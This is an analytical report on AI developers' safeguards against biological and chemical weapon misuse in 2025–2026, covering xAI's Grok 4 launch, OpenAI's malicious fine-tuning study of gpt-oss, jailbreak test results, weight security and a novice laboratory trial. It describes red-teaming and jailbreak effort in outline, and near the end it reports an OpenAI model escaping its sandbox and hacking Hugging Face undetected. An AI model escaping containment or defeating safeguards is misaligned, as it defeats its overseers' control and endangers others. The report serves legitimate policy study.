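xAI (2025) had set out its intentions in February, in the draft framework with placeholder thresholds. It intended to test future models on biology benchmarks before public deployment and to build in adequate safeguards before general release. It also planned to publish an updated version within three months, which would have been by late May.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
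|---|---|
| 20 February | xAI dates its draft framework |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card |
| 15 July | An outside tester reports simple keyword filters on some chemical, biological and self-harm queries |
| 20 August | xAI publishes a full framework and a Grok 4 model card, and claims filters for biological and chemical weapons |
| About a week later | Grok 4 still answers a direct request for a way to make a nerve agent; soon afterwards it stops |

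The programmer and writer Willison (2025) noted on 10 July that Grok 4 had no model card. The forum post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) reported that the first filters, added within six days of the release, stopped none of the methods its author had already described. xAI therefore had some protection by mid-July, but it was late and rudimentary, and an attacker could avoid it by changing a few words.

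Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the lack of documentation "reckless" and a break with other major laboratories' practice. He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI compared Grok 4 unfavourably with DeepSeek's R1. R1 was easy to jailbreak, but he joked that it "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported.

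Both men worked for competitors, so their judgments of xAI may be biased. But their main factual claim was easy to check, and xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed only the claim that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

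It is harder to say whether xAI broke a promise. It had not joined the White House pledge. The February draft covered only models "not currently in development", and outsiders do not know whether work on Grok 4 had begun by then. But xAI had also made the Seoul commitments, which had no such exception and included a promise to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

The launch fits the prediction about third-party protections, since xAI was trying to catch up with its rivals and left out a safeguard that mostly protects strangers. But the omission could also reflect a broader neglect of safety. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* observed that xAI had only a few safety staff, and in the same month as the launch an earlier version of Grok publicly praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised, and when it found related behaviour in Grok 4, it adjusted the model's instructions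 and published the details. It took only days to explain a fault that had embarrassed it in front of its users, but six weeks to give an account of the biological risk.

### What xAI claimed in August

xAI named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It had removed the safeguards for the tests reported in the card.

| Test | Example threshold in the February draft | Human experts | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, web |
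|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous knowledge) | 65% | n/a | 87% | 88% |

xAI gave Grok 4 only the virology questions that need no images, so the comparison with experts on that test is not quite fair. Even so, these results were a good reason to have filters at launch. If xAI had them before 9 July, it released the model knowing what it could do, and if it did not, it broke with the draft's plan to test first.

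xAI reported that it had put narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products because of these abilities. According to the framework it published the same day (xAI, 2025), the filters cover five steps towards a weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining or producing materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and laboratory methods. xAI chose the steps with specialists from SecureBio, RAND and other organisations.

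xAI's design is sensible, and in one respect more open than Google's, because readers can tell which topics xAI meant to block. The evidence that it worked was much weaker. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even with common jailbreaks. But those queries showed "clear intent" to commit a crime, and xAI wanted the model to refuse only when such intent was clear. If an attacker left out the intent, the filters would have to catch the request, and xAI published no test of the filters.

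Soon after xAI made these claims, AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. xAI's own framework lists the production of Schedule 1 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include sarin, among the steps to block. This does not fit the explanation, which AI Lab Watch had acknowledged as possible in an earlier post, that xAI might have meant the filters to be narrow. Grok 4 later began to refuse the request, so xAI seems to have claimed the safeguards before they were in place, at least for chemical weapons.

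The framework also set a pass mark of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who kept rewording a question would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a developer also needs to detect repeated attempts. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* found no plan for detecting them, no indication of whether the pass mark applied to jailbreaks and no statement that Grok 4 had met it.

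xAI treated its other pass mark loosely. It had promised to deploy only models that lied in less than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9%, and argued that the result mattered little for a coding tool. The framework contained no exception for coding tools.

Other passages were weaker in August than in the February draft. xAI removed the example numbers and the sentence calling safeguards adequate "only if" the model's scores stayed within the thresholds. The draft gave outside safety auditors as an example of trusted users who might receive dangerous answers, and the August version added large enterprise customers under contract. In the draft, xAI had promised to notify the police immediately of an imminent threat, but the new text let it decide whether this was warranted. However, the August version set an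 actual number as the pass mark, while the draft had only placeholders.

xAI claimed as well that its security would keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models. AI Lab Watch found this implausible and pointed out that a week later Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Code is not the same thing as weights, but the standard was supposed to stop determined outsiders, who can work through an insider.

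xAI was late on two counts with Grok 4, acknowledging the danger and describing its safeguards only after six weeks of public use. Its standard became more definite in one place but looser in several others. xAI said the safeguards covered both the web version and the API, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

xAI documented its later launches better. It published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described input filters for biological and chemical weapons, and xAI had trained these filters partly on attacks written by Grok. xAI (2025) replaced the August framework on 31 December, and by 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) had a further version, which concentrates on misuse and jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a section on biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards.

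xAI claimed in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) that its filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, which leaves open how it handles indirect ones. The card also reports that attackers who tried to hijack the model with malicious instructions succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4 through the API on the same benchmark. xAI may have changed how it ran the test, but taken at face value, the results show that a protection for users weakened while the biological filter stayed in place.

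### Why published weights change the problem

A person who downloads a model's weights receives few of the safeguards described so far.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier guard | Screens requests and answers | Absent, unless the user chooses to install one |
| Monitoring and account bans | Can find and exclude attackers | The developer sees no conversations and has no accounts to close |
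| Repair of a new jailbreak | Reaches all users at once | Old copies stay as they were |
| Refusal training | Holds until someone finds a jailbreak | Comes with the file, but the user can train it away |
| Filtering of training data | Leaves gaps in the model's knowledge | Leaves the same gaps, which the user must fill |

Only refusal training and data filtering are built into the model file, and refusal training is fairly easy to undo. Filtering out dangerous material before training is more durable because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned, though a model that can search the web may find some of it.

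A developer of open weights therefore has to show that its model would not be too dangerous to release even if an attacker removed its refusals and trained it further. It cannot argue, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, that good filters make a dangerous model safe. It also has to get this assessment right before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterward.

AI Lab Watch argued that a company that keeps its weights private need only ensure that its model gives attackers no more help than they can get from open, stolen or poorly guarded models. The argument holds only if the open models are equally capable, and in 2025 the developers of the best closed models believed theirs were ahead in biology.

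### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out the worst harm someone could do with the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

1. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
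2. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model could browse the web as it worked.
3. They ran the result through tests of biological risk and compared it with o3, OpenAI's closed model, and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

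They did the same for cyberattacks with a different set of tasks. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the other open models, but did not advance the frontier by much. On most biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to it without malicious training.

OpenAI based its argument for release on these two comparisons. Even in the worst case OpenAI could produce, the model was weaker than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, so it stayed below that threshold too. And attackers would gain little from it, because they could already download a model nearly as good. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous CBRN material out of the training data.

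A strength of the study is that OpenAI's staff had far more skill, data and computing power than a novice would. If they could not make the model dangerous, few people outside a well-funded laboratory could have done so at the time. The result is less reliable for later years, because the model file will remain in circulation while training methods and search tools improve.

The comparison with o3 is less reliable than it looks because o3's rating was in dispute. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the precautionary High rating to gpt-5-thinking, a model about as capable as o3 in biology. If that level of capability justified precaution for a hosted model, being somewhat below it leaves little margin for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release.

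When developers compare a new model with other open models, each open release raises the baseline for the next, a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum found in any moving baseline. OpenAI's first comparison guards against this if the company keeps using a fixed level of danger and does not rely only on the comparison with other open models.

OpenAI examined the risk of gpt-oss before release and had the two safeguards that can be distributed with a model file in place from the start. It kept its High threshold but was less cautious with gpt-oss than with its hosted models. No monitor covers the copies that people run themselves, and this will still be true of those copies in 2026.

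### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, Meta reported testing, partly with expert-designed tests, whether the model could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks with such weapons. Meta did not disclose the tests' method or scope, or say where Llama 4 fell in its own safety framework.

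| Developer and model | Published information on biological tests, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests took place; no method, scope or risk level |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Final safety tests on the released version; none on biology mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Meta's framework would have restricted a high-risk model to a core research team, so the release implies that Meta rated Llama 4 below high risk. Outsiders cannot check that rating, so they cannot tell whether Meta acknowledged the risk in time or whether the framework required any safeguards at release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised the framework's clear, outcome-based thresholds, but thought the trigger for action was too high and recommended more caution about releasing weights. Their criticism of the trigger concerns a flaw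 in the original commitment rather than any later weakening of it. Coverage was also limited, because once the weights were public, Meta could enforce safeguards only on the copies it ran itself.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The ranking covers safety practices in general, so Meta's rise does not show that it had become more open about biology.

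The Chinese developers had promised less. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and none was Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework that could require a biological test or a safeguard, so there are no written requirements to check for lowered standards. Z.ai, by contrast, had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and promised to publish a framework by early 2025. At the end of that year the institute was still urging it to publish its full framework, though Z.ai had agreed to let outside evaluators publish their findings uncensored.

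Chinese law filled part of the gap. The institute's reviewers praised binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, along with voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. These give Chinese companies a stronger baseline than their Western rivals in some areas, but labelling an answer about a pathogen does not make it less useful to an attacker.

Chinese researchers were studying catastrophic misuse even where companies published nothing about it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), issued by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July, assessed recent models in seven areas of risk, including biology and chemistry. Developers could use the assessment to inform their decisions, but it could not block a release.

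DeepSeek's standing had not recovered by July 2026, when Axios listed it among the companies with failing grades. Some of the best public evidence on how much DeepSeek's 2025 models could help an attacker came from OpenAI, which had used one of them as a baseline for gpt-oss. That evidence probably understates the danger, because OpenAI trained only its own model to be as harmful as possible and tested the others without further training.

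## How much protection did the safeguards give?

A developer can install every safeguard it promised and still fail to protect people if attackers can break or bypass them. Tests after release suggest that the best filters of 2025 made biological misuse considerably harder, though British government testers still broke every system they tried. The filters did not protect against people who stole a model's weights or downloaded an open model of similar ability.

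How much harm the filters prevented also depends on how much the models could have helped an attacker. The largest laboratory trial so far suggests that in mid-2025 the models gave novices a little help with most tasks, and possibly none.

### How long the filters held out against experts

The most useful measure of a filter is how much work it takes to beat, because no serious developer claims that its filter is unbeatable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart by how long a specialist needed to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. It took 10 minutes on the older system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours on the newer one, which required a new attack.

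The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure compares two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, so it does not establish the general trend that the wording suggests. Also, 7 hours is only one working day for a specialist.

The Institute expected a novice to need far longer, but a novice can copy a jailbreak once someone has published it. Fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore matters about as much as the strength of the filter. When an attack worked, the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

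The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The effort needed to find them varied widely, even among recent releases. Some systems were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Biology was among the best-defended subjects. Coverage could be uneven even within one subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

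More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. If so, companies with weaker safeguards have usually chosen to put their effort elsewhere.

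Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What journalists and ordinary users got

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reported tests of one known type of jailbreak on OpenAI's cheaper and older models, which the company's most publicized safeguards may not cover. The questions covered explosives, fraud, and chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biology, so the results do not measure biological safeguards alone.

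| OpenAI model | Share of tests in which the jailbreak worked | How people could get the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% (20 tests) | ChatGPT's main model |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | ChatGPT's fallback after a user reaches a message limit |
| o4-mini | 93% | An older model still available in ChatGPT |
| gpt-oss, both sizes | 97.2% (243 of 250 tests) | Free download |

GPT-5's clean result is encouraging but comes from few tests. A model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

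The result for GPT-5-mini matters more in practice because free users reached this model after ten messages in five hours, so an attacker could get to it simply by sending more messages. OpenAI had two small GPT-5 models, and its published description of the biological monitors covers only one of them. NBC News did not specify which one it tested. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the monitors missed many dangerous answers or the model had no monitors.

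NBC News took a jailbreak that worked on OpenAI's models and used it to ask the latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It failed on all four, but because the journalists had started with a prompt that worked on OpenAI's models, this does not show that the other models were safer overall.

Even when a model answered a dangerous question, the answer was not necessarily useful. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about biological weapons from the larger gpt-oss model for NBC News. She said many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

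In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on what real users had asked, relying partly on unnamed current and former employees of AI companies. Several outlets summarised the investigation, but their accounts count as one piece of evidence because they share that source. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons, and that most of them, according to OpenAI, had asked about poisons. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests.

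Some requests got through. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays employees' view that high school biology students could have followed some of the step-by-step answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts, which blocked further questions but left users with the answers they already had. It did not inform the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

The Decoder also relays that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers, and that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. It does not say whether the filters changed as a result.

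### Could someone steal the weights?

By August 2025, four companies were relying on their security to keep the weights of their most capable models away from extremists. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, compared their claims that month.

| Developer | What it claimed | Stein-Perlman's assessment | Plans for stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not insiders with access to the relevant systems | Adequate if true, but the insider exclusion is dubious | A standard to stop theft by states, due when AI dramatically speeds up AI development |
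| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above RAND level 2 | To write a higher standard in future |
| Google DeepMind | RAND level 2 | Credible but too low | Up to level 4, due when AI can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated attacker without state backing | Very implausible | None stated |

Google DeepMind's claim was the most modest and therefore the easiest to believe. Stein-Perlman considered level 3 appropriate for the models of 2025. He doubted xAI's claim partly because few technology companies are that secure, and even Google did not claim to be. On the day xAI made its claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

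Protection against criminals and terrorists is also weaker than it seems, because a state could steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly, allowing extremists to get a copy without attacking the developer. Stein-Perlman noted that the companies avoid discussing this possibility. Ruling it out would require level 5 security, but he thought that even a safety-focused company should not build that alone, partly because less careful rivals were pushing companies to move quickly.

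His table of claims is hard to update because outsiders still have so little information. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, since they rarely disclose it. One of its reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching its capability levels to RAND's security levels, but that is praise for the plan and doesn't show whether the defences work.

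That same month, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face undetected, according to The Decoder. The incident gave some reason to doubt OpenAI's security against theft, which is a different problem from containing a model but also depends on controlling what leaves the company's systems.

### Why the easiest route matters most

An attacker will take the easiest route to the help they need. If beating a hosted model's filters took a specialist seven hours, and removing the refusals from an equally capable open model took one hour, the attacker would use the open model and the filters would add nothing to their work.

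A filter therefore withholds only the help that its model can give beyond what the best unprotected model offers. If the model is stolen, anyone who obtains a copy can get that extra help immediately. Open releases reduce the filter's protection more slowly, and developers cannot prevent their competitors from publishing models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* system card reports that the larger gpt-oss model comes close to o4-mini on standard tests of ability. Even a perfect filter on o4-mini would therefore have given little protection in most subjects, since anyone could download a model that was nearly as capable. Biology may be an exception, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss.

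External estimates that the UK AI Security Institute cites put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap applied to biology, open models would have caught up with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, between late September 2025 and late January 2026. But the estimates cover general ability, and an open model trained on filtered data could lag further behind on dangerous topics. The institute tested such filtering on open protein models and found it effective, though a determined person might be able to undo it with further training.

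Filters still have some use. The Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. A buffer of a few months could help a great deal if someone uses it to improve defences against disease, but very little otherwise.

### Was the danger real?

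The case for biological safeguards depends on the models being able to give dangerous help. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon in 2024. Its researchers questioned three models from that year, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. If they were right, the developers acknowledged the danger about a year late, and at least one capable model was already free to download.

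Accurate guidance helps only someone who can carry it out. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. The effect is large, but it applies to writing a protocol, not to carrying one out.

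*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half had the internet without AI, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

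Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval or p-value) |
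|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, so the result does not suggest that AI made people perform worse, but it also cannot exclude a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

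After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose to combine all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from about 0.75 to 2.6 and a roughly 85% chance that the effect was positive. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. AI therefore most likely gave a modest benefit, though the trial did not establish one.

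The participants' difficulties help explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells rather than just describe it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reported that heavier users succeeded more often in its own laboratory studies, but it has published few details of them.

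The trial had good protections against bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The trial supports only limited conclusions about the safeguards of 2025. It used some of the same models that the developers had just placed under stronger protections, and without their filters those models helped few beginners become competent in virology within eight weeks. The filters therefore probably prevented less harm by novices than one would have expected from the models' scores on biology tests. That does not make the precaution a mistake, because the companies had to decide in the summer of 2025 and these results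 did not appear until February 2026.

The trial provides much less information about other attackers. It did not cover trained biologists or teams, and OpenAI's experts had expected people with some laboratory experience to gain the most from ChatGPT agent. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attack harder. But participants could use the models only during sessions, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

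The study by Hong and colleagues provides little evidence about later models. The upper end of its interval, 2.6 times, applies to the systems of mid-2025 and to people who had received four hours of training in using them. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended. In mid-2025, the UK AI Security Institute first saw models beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, and such help might have made a difference to beginners who got stuck. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, and expected both the tools and people's skill with them to improve.

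A new trial with human participants would be the obvious way to settle this, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it reviewed had run one on the flagship model under review. Anthropic had run one for Opus 4, but the institute noted in December 2025 that the company's latest round of testing did not include one.

### How outside experts graded the companies

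Few direct measurements exist, so the broadest comparison of the companies comes from expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a regular index of the companies' safety practices. Its staff collect public documents and survey answers, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six results.

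The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators, eight reviewers and evidence up to 8 November. The summer 2026 edition used 37 indicators, seven reviewers and evidence up to 3 June. The overall scores below run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The "Risk assessment" area covers outside testing and tests for dangerous abilities.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
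|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | n/a | 0.33 | n/a | F |

The ranking puts Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits the record on biological safeguards. Small differences between editions mean little, because the panel and the indicators changed and reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously, but it has several possible causes. The company did not answer the survey in 2026, and reviewers also marked it down because Grok produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

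The overall score also covers matters unrelated to biology, such as privacy, whistleblowing and, since 2026, military work. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement against developing superintelligence, so the index partly rewards agreement with its publisher.

The reviewers also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The December edition dropped two indicators based on one-off tests of how well safeguards resisted attack, one of them by the UK AI Security Institute, because nobody could repeat those tests on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety that include jailbreak resistance and bioweapon misuse. These are easier to repeat for each new model, but they do not measure how many hours a determined expert would need to get past the safeguards.

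## Did competition change the commitments themselves?

Competition changed what developers promised more than it changed the biological safeguards they used. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or widened a clause that lets them weaken their protections in response to what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to hold back any model it could not make safe enough, giving competition as one of its reasons, but it kept its promise to filter out biological misuse.

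No developer is known to have formally invoked its clause. Laws in California and the European Union now make it harder for companies to ignore the frameworks they publish, but the companies still decide most of what goes into them.

### What the clauses allow

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened this clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose first frameworks had no such clause, added theirs in February and April 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, documents these changes.

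| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the developer must disclose | How far protections may fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | The change itself, and information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | They must stay above the rival's, and the overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully increase |
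| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | The overall risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's own | No limit, but Anthropic must press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specified | No limit |
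| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar ability have weaker security | Nothing specified | No limit, but the passage covers only security levels |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions, but how far it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards depends on the rival. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could cut its own substantially and still have stronger ones. The remaining check would be the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that requirement.

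Anthropic could act on a forecast because its clause also covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest in February 2025, but the company narrowed it seven months later, so the clauses have not all changed in the same direction.

Williams and colleagues counted at least six developers, out of thirteen with published frameworks, that compared their models with competitors' in some way, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta applies its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". On a literal reading, two companies with this rule and equally dangerous models could each point to the other's model, and neither model would count as critical.

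### The argument from marginal risk

The clauses rest on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds compared with some baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total danger. If attackers can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a filter on an equally capable model may only send them to the rival's. Anthropic wrote that in such a case the extra risk from lowering its safeguards would be "small". A company following the keep-or-drop rule would reach the same conclusion.

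Williams and colleagues found the reasoning plausible but doubted that a company could know when it applied. The company would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's. Companies also keep some safeguards confidential, so a rival's safeguards may look weaker than they are.

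For misuse, the argument needs three further conditions:

- **Attackers know about the riskier model.** GovAI's researchers considered this questionable, since attackers may simply use the best-known model.
- **Attackers can switch to it easily.** This is probably true in most cases, but running an open-weight model takes equipment and some skill.
- **Attackers gain nothing from using both models.** The researchers thought this unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker could combine them.

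Even if every company judged its own case correctly, small increases in risk could add up. Suppose six developers each relax a safeguard twice a year, and each change raises the total risk by 3%, which the company responsible considers negligible. After two years, the 24 changes would have doubled the total risk. Williams and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" dynamic and thought it most likely where no regulator was monitoring the total risk. None of the three developers' clauses limits the combined effect of all companies' adjustments.

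They also feared a faster decline, in which one careless company sets the standard and the others follow to avoid losing business. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's is meant to prevent this. The promise would slow the decline, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's.

Other industries also measure marginal risk, but rarely against a competitor's failings. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on another airline. Williams and colleagues add that a company that weakens a safeguard may face greater legal liability, since it has already acknowledged the danger. Courts in some places hold each contributor to a harm responsible, even if the harm would have happened without that contributor.

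A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more favourable to OpenAI's clause. Its author did not trust the company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals', but thought a promise to announce any reduction was better than no promise. A company with a recognised way to admit that its safeguards are inadequate may also be more willing to do so. These are reasonable arguments for the disclosure requirement, which Google DeepMind's clause lacks.

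### Has anyone invoked a clause?

No developer is known to have formally invoked its clause. The best opportunity came in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without meaningful biological filters. Grok 4 was about as capable in biology as OpenAI's o3, so a company that wanted to invoke its clause could have argued that a rival had crossed the threshold without safeguards. Instead, OpenAI and Google DeepMind switched on stronger safeguards over the next few weeks, and Anthropic kept the ones it had.

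OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, arguing that attackers could already download models nearly as good. But it had judged gpt-oss to be below the High threshold, so it had no required safeguards to lower and did not need the clause.

Anthropic never announced that it had used its clause before replacing the policy that contained it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, the company still wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The evidence that Google DeepMind did not use its clause is weaker, because that clause does not require an announcement.

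An unconfirmed report from November 2026 leaves a little doubt. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its stock market listing, but does not identify which part. The article also covers criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activation may have concerned automated AI research. Activating part of a safety policy more often means adding protections than removing them.

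### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

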